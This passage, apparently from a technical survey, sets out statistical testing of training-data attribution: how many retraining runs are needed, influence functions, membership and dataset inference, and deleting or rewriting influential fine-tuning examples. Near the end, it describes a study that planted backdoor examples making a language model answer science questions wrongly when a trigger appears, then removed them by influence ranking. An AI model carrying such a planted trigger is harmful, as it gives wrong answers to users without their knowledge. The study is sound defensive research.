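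A different score function recovers part of this loss. The analyst can fit a model that gives both features the same coefficient and use its residual times $x_i - x_j$ as the score. If feature $i$ matters more, the score tends to be positive. Swapping the features reverses the sign of $x_i - x_j$ without changing the residual, so altered observations tend to have negative scores. If the rest of the model is accurate, the same theoretical condition requires a gap of only about 0.32, and halving that gap takes four times as much data.

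Mehrabi and Rossi also give a bound for classification. The labels $y$ are $+1$ or $-1$, the features are independent normal variables with variance 1 and mean $y\mu$, and the score is $y\,x^{\top}\hat\theta$, which measures how far an observation lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Features $i$ and $j$ have symmetric influence exactly when $\mu_i = \mu_j$. The test has the required power if

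$$|\mu_i - \mu_j| \ge \Phi^{-1}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta\right)\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert\hat\theta\rVert}{|\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_j|}.$$

The accuracy of $\hat\theta$ doesn't appear in this bound. The fraction reaches its smallest value, 1, when the score uses only the two features under test and gives them opposite weights. In the simulation, the means were proportional to 1, 2, ..., 10, and the largest gap was 0.46. With 5,000 observations and the corrected $\Delta$, the best two-feature score can detect a gap of 0.12. Using the true means as $\hat\theta$ would make an excellent classifier, but the smallest gap it would be guaranteed to detect between the features with the lowest and highest means is 0.38, because the other eight features add noise to the score.

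A poorly fitting model reduces the test's power but doesn't affect its calibration. In the regression simulation, the five pairs of features with equal coefficients had rejection rates below 0.1 at every noise level. A rejection is therefore still valid evidence even when the model fits poorly. A failure to reject may mean that the features matter equally, that the sample is too small, or that the model didn't capture the difference.

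### How many training runs a test needs

For retraining tests, the number of runs plays the part of the sample size. Suppose a researcher trains $m$ models with an example and $m$ without it, using independent seeds. The output has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, and removing the example changes its average by $d$. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a power of 0.8, the expected difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond that cut-off, so

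$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}, \qquad m \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2.$$

If removing the dalmatian changes the loss on the sheep by one run-to-run standard deviation, about 16 runs with the dalmatian and 16 without are enough to detect the change reliably. If the change is a tenth of a standard deviation, the researcher needs 1,570 of each. Nguyen and colleagues used ten of each, which would reliably detect only effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or more if the seeds were independent, so a high p-value from such an experiment is weak evidence against smaller effects.

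Tests of many examples can share the same full-data models. If there are enough of these models, their average is known almost exactly, and each example needs only half as many training runs that leave it out. But correcting for many tests increases the number of runs again. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 images raises the factor from 15.7 to 58.

Matching runs that share a seed, as in the paired t-test, can reduce the number of runs far more. When the matched outputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of pairs is

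$$m \approx 15.7\,(1 - \rho)\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2.$$

Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation takes 1,570 runs of each kind if the runs are unpaired. It takes 157 pairs if the correlation within pairs is 0.9, and fewer than 20 if it is 0.99.

Pairing doesn't change the average effect that the test measures, as long as the researcher draws many seeds. Repeating the comparison with one fixed seed would measure only the effect for that seed, which may not hold for others. If removing an example also reshuffles all the later batches, most of the correlation between the paired runs is lost.

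### Why larger datasets are harder

The effect of one example usually shrinks as the dataset grows. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, prove bounds on the change in a prediction after removing one of $n$ training examples. Let $\beta^*$ be the vector of true parameters. Ignoring factors that grow very slowly with $n$, they find that the largest effects are

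$$\text{of order } \frac{\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2}{n} \text{ on the example's own prediction, and at most of order } \frac{\lVert\beta^*\rVert}{n} \text{ on an unrelated one.}$$

If the parameters are of moderate size, $\lVert\beta^*\rVert^2$ is roughly proportional to the number of parameters $p$. The own-prediction bound then matches the average leverage in linear regression, $p/n$. With 10,000 parameters and a million training examples, the own-prediction bound is about 0.01 and the other bound is about 0.0001, up to constants. Detecting an effect 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many independent runs. Retraining tests are therefore much more likely to find an example that closely resembles the test example than one with a remote connection to it.

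If effects shrink in proportion to $1/n$ while training noise stays the same, the ratio $s/d$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the required number of runs grows in proportion to $n^2$. For example, if an effect takes 1,570 runs of each kind to detect in a dataset of 1,000 examples, a comparable effect in a dataset of 100,000 takes 15.7 million. Each run also takes about 100 times as long if the number of passes through the data stays the same, so the total computation grows by a factor of about a million.

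This calculation depends on assumptions that need not hold for neural networks. The main theorems of Tong and colleagues require fewer parameters than training examples and a loss that determines the fit well, so their setting has no training noise. Larger datasets usually go with larger models, which may have a larger $\lVert\beta^*\rVert$, and an example's effect on its near-duplicates may then shrink more slowly than $1/n$. Training noise may also fall as the dataset grows. If it fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the number of runs needed would grow only in proportion to $n$.

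With shared seeds, the number of runs needed might not grow with $n$. Two matched runs differ only because one of them lacks the example. If training is stable, a smaller disturbance produces a proportionally smaller difference, so the average effect and its variation between pairs both shrink as $1/n$. But if training amplifies small disturbances until matched runs differ as much as independent ones, sharing seeds doesn't help. A small pilot experiment can show which case is closer, since it only has to estimate the correlation between matched runs.

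### Single-example effects measured over many runs

After influence functions failed to match the results of retraining, some researchers concluded that they can't predict leave-one-out effects in deep networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the earlier work used too few training runs. Their approach, distributional data attribution, tries to predict the distribution of outputs over training runs instead of the output of a single run.

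Unrolled differentiation makes these predictions by following a training run step by step and tracking how the parameters would have shifted if the example had carried slightly less weight. At every step, the curvature of the loss modifies the shift accumulated so far, and the example adds a new contribution whenever it is in the batch. Scaling the final shift and adding it to the trained model's parameters gives an approximate sample from the models trained without the example. Repeating this for many seeds gives an approximate distribution of those models.

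Mlodozeniec and colleagues reached a correlation of nearly 0.9 by averaging over hundreds of seeds, using a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight features. When they compared predictions with the outputs of individual retrained networks, the correlation was close to zero. The output distributions for different removed examples overlapped almost completely, and their averages differed only slightly. They chose the seeds for the full-data and retrained networks independently, so the high correlation between averages didn't depend on matched runs.

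A high correlation across examples doesn't mean that each individual effect is detectable, because the correlation pools evidence from many examples while a p-value concerns only one. Suppose the variance of the training noise is 70 times the variance of the true effects between examples. Averaging over 300 seeds would then give a perfect predictor a correlation of 0.9 with the measured averages. But an effect of typical size would be only about two standard errors from zero, even if the full-data average were known exactly, and a test at the 0.05 level would miss it nearly half the time.

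The distributional approach also justifies influence functions without requiring a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that when training converges to a local minimum, under conditions that include a shrinking learning rate, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. In the concrete network, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed very little. A researcher can therefore average influence functions over many trained networks without retraining for each example. Using more seeds reduces the noise in this average, but not any error in the approximation.

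### The study with 2,550 language models

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, measured how removing a single training example affects GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text as training data and chose 50 of them at random for removal. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 models. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters, data order and batches, except that the batch with the removed passage had seven passages instead of eight.

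They then averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds for each removed passage and each of 487 test passages. For every test passage, they ranked the 50 removals by measured effect and by predicted influence. The rank correlation between the two orderings averaged 0.397 for LoRIF, their compressed form of influence functions, and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method.

This is good evidence that the measurements contain real effects, because random measurement errors would have no systematic relation to the predictions. The reported 95% interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, is probably too narrow, because Li and colleagues computed it by resampling the test passages, which all share the same 50 removals and the same 2,550 models. Even if all 487 test passages carried the same information and counted as one, a correlation of 0.397 over 50 removals would have a p-value of about 0.004. LoRIF's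 small advantage over LoGRA is less certain, since it might not hold if a different 50 passages were removed.

The study gives no p-values for individual passages. With 50 matched pairs, a test at the 0.05 level has a power of 0.8 to detect an effect of about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the paired differences. There are 24,350 combinations of a removed passage and a test passage, so correcting for multiple testing would considerably increase the effect size needed for the same power.

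It is also unclear how much of the gap between 0.397 and a perfect correlation comes from prediction errors and how much from measurement noise. The researchers could find out by averaging the effects separately over two groups of 25 seeds and correlating the two sets of averages. If that correlation were 0.5, for example, the averages over all 50 seeds would have a reliability of 0.67, and even a perfect method could only reach a correlation of about 0.82 with them.

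Reinforcement learning adds another source of noise because the model collects its own training data. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *RL-IF* that removing one record barely changes the final policy, while random events in the environment make retrained policies vary a lot. They used 256 retraining runs to measure the effects of such removals in FrozenLake, a simple grid game. Their full influence estimate, which includes a removal's effect on data collected later, had an average correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects. For two simulated robots, they validated the method by removing 4,096 records at a time.

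### Effects on the spread of outputs

A test that compares averages can miss an example whose removal makes training less consistent. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing the example with the largest effect on the overall distribution of predictions changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

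They also ranked 20 random subsets of the training data, each containing 10% of the examples, by their effect on the average output and by their effect on its variance. Averaged over test examples, the top two subsets in each ranking overlapped by 8% for the concrete network and 11% for a network that classifies handwritten digits. Random rankings would give 10%. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%.

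Changes in variance also take many runs to detect. If the outputs are normally distributed, detecting a doubling of the variance with a power of 0.8 takes about 66 independent runs with the example and 66 without it. Detecting an increase of 10% takes about 3,500 of each.

### Removing groups and screening candidates

Researchers can save many runs by removing several examples at once. If removing any one of $k$ examples changes the output by $d$ in the same direction, and the effects add up, removing all of them changes it by $kd$. Detecting this larger change takes $k^2$ times fewer runs than detecting a change of $d$. For 128 examples, that is more than 16,000 times fewer.

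For each of ten test passages, Li and colleagues deleted the 128 passages with the highest LoRIF scores from a training set of 232,585. They used only three seeds. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, rose by 0.87 on average. Deleting the 128 with the lowest scores reduced it by 0.07. Such an experiment can show that a group of passages matters, but it can't establish the influence of any single passage in the group.

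Screening also saves runs, by reducing the number of examples to test. A researcher can rank 10,000 images with an attribution method that takes little compute, then retrain without each of the top 20 in turn. Correcting for 20 tests instead of 10,000 halves the number of runs needed per image. The p-values stay calibrated if the retraining uses fresh seeds, because the training noise in the new runs is then independent of the ranking.

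The theory of Tong and colleagues supports using TRAK, which relies on compressed gradients, to screen for influential examples, but not trusting its exact ranking. TRAK replaces the model with a linear approximation, and the bound on the resulting error is of the same order as the influence itself. Compressing the gradients can add more error. Strongly influential examples still tend to score much higher than weakly influential ones, but the order within each group may be wrong. Researchers should therefore shortlist more candidates than the number of influential examples they hope to find.

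## What a significant result says about a model's behaviour

With enough training runs, a researcher could establish that the dalmatian image raises the classifier's loss on the sheep image. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the dalmatian image made the classifier call the sheep a dog. Its effect may be far too small to change the label, or dozens of other images may have had a similar effect.

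### Significance and size

The case for testing is strongest when a false finding would harm someone. An author who accuses a company of training on a book without permission needs evidence that would rarely turn up if the company had not trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that such evidence requires a known false positive rate. Most membership tests don't have one, because nobody outside the company can retrain the model with the book left out to see how it would behave.

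The paper accepts a few exceptions. In one, the author draws a random string from a large set of candidates and hides it in the text before publishing. If the model never saw the text, the published string is no more likely than any other candidate to have the lowest loss. With 1,000 candidates, an author who accuses a company only when the published string has the lowest loss will accuse an innocent company with probability 0.001. This works like the conditional randomisation test, except that the author supplies the randomness.

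*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) also gives priority to avoiding false accusations. It judges membership tests by how many training examples they find at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, instead of by average accuracy. Most earlier tests did poorly by this standard.

The argument for estimating effect sizes instead is that removing almost any training example has some effect, so a test with enough runs will reject the null hypothesis. Suppose that removing an image changes the average loss on the sheep by 0.001, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. No user would notice the change, but a test on 1,570 matched pairs of runs would detect it with a power of 0.8 if the losses within pairs had a correlation of 0.99.

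A significant result establishes the direction of an effect, which matters to someone deciding whether to delete an image, but not that the effect is large enough to act on. To judge that, an analyst can test against a tolerance instead of zero, as Mehrabi and Rossi do with $\tau$, or report a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval contains every effect size that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. The table shows three possible results for an analyst who cares only about changes in loss of more than 0.01.

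| Estimated change in loss | 95% confidence interval | p-value for zero effect | Larger than 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.00006 | no |
| 0.020 | −0.039 to 0.079 | 0.50 | unclear |
| 0.050 | 0.030 to 0.070 | 0.0000006 | yes |

The change of 0.002 is highly statistically significant but negligible in size. The estimate of 0.020 is ten times as large but not significant, and its interval includes both zero and a large effect.

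The analyst has to choose the tolerance based on the purpose of the analysis, because it can't be determined from the data. Suppose a classifier mistakes a sheep for a dog, and its logit for "dog" is 1.5 higher than its logit for "sheep". A training image whose removal narrows this gap by 0.01 did not cause the mistake on its own, however small its p-value.

### Membership and influence

An exact null hypothesis is plausible for membership, because a text that was never in the training data had no effect on the model. But a single text gives a weak signal. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) followed 16.8 million texts, each in the training data of about 64 models. On average, the test identified a text as training data in 54.3% of the models that had trained on it, and its decisions about individual texts were highly unstable.

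Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, combine the signals from many texts:

1. The author supplies published texts that the company may have used, and comparable texts that it can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts.
2. For each text, compute 52 membership scores from the model's outputs. One of them compares the model's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.
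3. On part of the texts, fit a linear regression that uses the scores to tell published from unpublished texts.
4. Apply the regression to the remaining texts, and compare the two averages with a t-test.

The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the published texts. Maini and colleagues tried the method on the Pythia language models, which were trained on a public collection called the Pile. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts, the p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile. When they compared held-out texts with other held-out texts, the p-value was always above 0.1.

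The absence of false positives owes something to a cautious calculation. Maini and colleagues repeated the test on ten random splits of the texts and combined the p-values as

$$p = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{10}(1 - p_i).$$

Ten p-values of 0.05 give a combined p-value of 0.40. If the individual p-values are calibrated, the combined p-value falls below 0.1 at most about 2% of the time under the null hypothesis, however strongly the splits depend on each other.

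But the separate p-values are calibrated only if the published and unpublished texts come from the same distribution and the t-test's other assumptions hold. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) show in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that these assumptions can easily fail. They shuffled one blogger's posts, fine-tuned a model on some of them, and ran the test on others that the model had not been trained on. With five passages from each post, the p-value was 0.002, and with ten or more it was below 0.001. An arbiter would have wrongly concluded that those posts were in the training data.

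Zhao and colleagues attribute this to small differences in topic between the two sets of posts. They had assigned the posts at random, so these differences arose by chance. Passages from the same post resemble each other, so a t-test that treats them as independent underestimates how large chance differences can be. A dishonest author could also create a difference by choosing unusual texts for the comparison.

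Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested dataset inference and two other methods on 25 models, and 201 of 335 results were correct. When the comparison texts were unseen by the model and came from the same source as the texts being tested, dataset inference produced no false positives in 16 trials and detected 12 of 16 true cases. It did produce false positives when the two sets differed in distribution, as a benchmark's training and test questions may.

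Even a correct finding of membership says little about influence. The two hypotheses coincide when the prediction in question is the model's prediction of the training example itself, because both then ask whether training on the example changed the model's loss on it. For other predictions, the influence function gives only an upper bound. If the curvature matrix $H$ is positive definite, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that

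$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})^2 \le \mathcal{I}(z, z)\,\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_{\text{test}}).$$

To a first approximation, an example with no effect on its own loss has no effect on any other example's loss. But an example can affect its own loss without affecting any other's. For instance, if $H$ is the identity matrix and two examples have the gradients (3, 0) and (0, 3), each has an influence of −9 on its own loss and none on the other's.

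A novelist can prove that a company trained a model on her books without showing that the books taught it to write dialogue or affected its answer to a medical question. If enough websites quote her sentences, the model might predict them just as well without training on the books. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often misclassify close neighbours of training examples as training examples. They conclude that these tests can identify a group of similar examples that the model has memorised, but not which of them it trained on.

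### Searching a whole corpus

A company that wants to know which training examples caused one answer may have a billion candidates. To report a single finding among a billion tests at a false discovery rate of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires a p-value of at most

$$\frac{0.1}{10^9} = 10^{-10}.$$

A randomisation test with 1,000 redraws can't produce a p-value below 1/1,001, which is about ten million times too large to detect one influential example alone. Detecting it would take ten billion redraws for each candidate. With only 1,000, the procedure could yield findings only if about ten million examples reached the minimum p-value. About a million would reach it by chance even if no example had any influence.

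A normal approximation can give small p-values without all these redraws. A two-sided p-value of $10^{-10}$ corresponds to 6.5 standard errors, and reaching it with a power of 0.8 takes only about seven times as many training runs as a single test at the 0.05 level. But the approximation is almost impossible to check that far into the tail. If the statistic followed a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, a value this extreme would be nearly 4,000 times as likely as the normal distribution implies.

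Membership tests face the same problem. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) measures how well each example fits the distribution of data outside the training set, converts that fit into a probability, and adjusts the probabilities for the number of examples. A probability calculated by ranking an example among $n$ known non-members can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$.

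Testing groups reduces the number of tests. An analyst could divide a billion examples into 1,000 groups of a million, divide any significant group into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and then test the members of any significant smaller group individually. If one group is significant at each stage, this takes 3,000 tests, and a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.000017 or less. Each stage needs new training runs, because the same chance variation that made a group significant could otherwise make its parts significant too.

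A group of a million training examples almost certainly has some effect on any prediction, so nearly every large group would be significant given enough runs. The analyst would have to follow the largest effects rather than significance, and these may not lead to the most influential example, because its effect is tiny next to the combined effect of the other 999,999 and because helpful and harmful examples in the same group can cancel out.

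Screening the examples first and testing only a shortlist on new runs is usually more practical. If a billion examples had no influence and their estimates had independent normal noise, the largest estimate would typically be about six standard errors above zero, but the same example's estimates on new runs would average zero. New runs also give an unbiased estimate of a real effect, which the estimates used for the ranking would exaggerate. With a shortlist of 20, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, which a randomisation test with 1,000 redraws can reach.

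### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

A shortlist helps only if the ranking puts the right examples near the top. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its experiments. It gives several reasons, the most basic being that a model's parameters can change without its behaviour changing.

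In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tested whether deleting the examples at the top of such rankings removes the behaviour. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 25,000 examples and picked seven behaviours that changed after fine-tuning, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they deleted the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest attributions and trained again. They computed the attributions using influence functions, methods based on the model's internal activations, and a second language model that judged every example. With few exceptions, deleting these examples worked no better than deleting random ones. Refusing harmful requests was the only behaviour they could reliably filter out.

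Fewer than 0.2% of the examples mentioned valid feelings or concerns, yet deleting 10% of the data did not reduce how often the model called feelings or concerns valid. Training only on programming problems also produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning data brings them out. In that case, no small set of fine-tuning examples causes the behaviours, and a test is right not to reject the null hypothesis for each example.

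The rankings were also imperfect. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model give harmful answers on other topics. Then, for each method, they deleted the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Method of choosing examples | Risky examples among the 6,000 deleted | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
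| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Classifier on internal activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Selecting examples with influence functions identified many more of the risky ones than chance would, but deleting the selected examples reduced harmful answers only slightly more than deleting random ones did.

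The findings on bold type are less certain. Rosser and Lee removed the bold from training documents and saw no reduction in the model's use of it. A commenter on their post reports that a quick replication found a reduction when the bold was removed from the right documents.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether influential examples are poor targets or whether deleting them is the wrong way to use them. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples and chose 1,600 from each end of the ranking. Giving more weight to the "helpful" examples at one end should increase abstention, while giving more weight to the "harmful" examples at the other should reduce it.

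Luo and colleagues retrained four language models after deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight, keeping the data in the same order each time. The effects were unstable, rarely better than for random examples, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight or number of examples didn't produce a consistent pattern.

They then replaced only the answers in the chosen examples with statements such as "I am unable to provide a useful response". The table shows how often the retrained models abstained when they should have.

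| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in all eight comparisons. Most of the percentages are consistent with a test set of 610 unanswerable questions, which would give each percentage a standard error of about two points. The 1.8-point gap for Gemma's harmful examples could therefore be chance, but most of the other gaps are too large to be.

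A similar experiment on refusing harmful requests gave a sharper contrast. The original OLMo2-7B model scored 0.841 for safety on HarmBench. Deleting the most helpful examples lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random ones lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the helpful examples so that the model agreed to every request lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples.

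These results show what the examples could teach a model if rewritten, but not what the original examples taught it. Rewriting the examples at either end of the ranking increased abstention, even though the influence function had given the two ends opposite signs. Both ends contained many questions about things nobody can know, and rewriting the answers to such questions is an obvious way to teach abstention. Topic doesn't fully explain the increase, though. When Luo and colleagues chose examples by how strongly the model's activations marked a question as unanswerable, rewriting them to encourage abstention had much less effect, probably because many of them already contained abstentions.

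Deleting influential training examples can work well when a behaviour has a small, distinct cause. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted examples that made a language model answer science questions wrongly when a trigger appeared in a particular context. They then ranked the training data with TracIn, using the answer's logit as the behaviour to explain, and deleted the top 10%. The attack's success rate fell from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions.

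The ranking separated planted examples from the rest much less well when the behaviour measured was the average loss over the whole response instead of the answer's logit. The score for this separation fell from 0.87 to 0.48, where random ranking gives about 0.1. The response includes a long explanation, which dilutes the signal from the answer. A significant influence on the response loss may therefore do little to explain why the model chose the wrong answer.

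### Settings that a p-value takes for granted

An influence score also depends on settings that the analyst chooses. To stop the inverse Hessian from enlarging nearly flat directions enormously, analysts usually add a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.0001, and the test gradient is (1, 0.005). Training example A has the gradient (1, 0), and B has (0, 1). Leaving out the sign, their influences are

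$$A: \frac{1}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad B: \frac{0.005}{0.0001 + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.0001$, B has 25 times as much influence as A. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it has half as much.

A p-value based on repeated training runs at one value of $\lambda$ doesn't show whether the result depends on $\lambda$. If B ranked ahead of A in all 20 runs with the smaller $\lambda$, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.000002. The larger $\lambda$ could put A ahead in all 20 runs, with the same p-value. An analyst who tries several settings and reports the most significant result also raises the false positive rate above the stated level. With ten independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% if there are no real effects.

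Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* that most attribution methods are sensitive to their hyperparameters. They scored each method by how well it predicted the outputs of 50 models retrained on random subsets of the data. In one experiment, raising the hyperparameter $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score for influence functions. The best settings also varied between tasks. Computing attributions from the network after five epochs of training worked best for a classifier of handwritten digits but poorly for a larger image classifier.

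A conditional randomisation test avoids the problem because its p-values stay calibrated for any $\lambda$ the analyst fixes in advance. Retraining without an example doesn't involve $\lambda$, though its result still depends on the learning rate and other training settings.

Choosing good settings takes a lot of computation because checking them normally requires retraining. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose $\lambda$ without retraining, but other settings must still be chosen. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of the curvature matrix, from the exact Hessian to the roughest common approximation, in small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. More accurate curvature generally gave better attributions, but the size of an approximation's error was a poor predictor of how much it reduced attribution quality. Early in training,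 replacing the exact Hessian with its most accurate substitute accounted for only 3.5% of the total approximation error but 72% of the loss in attribution quality. The comparison required about 5,000 retrained networks for each experimental setting, which would be enough to test a shortlist of images directly.
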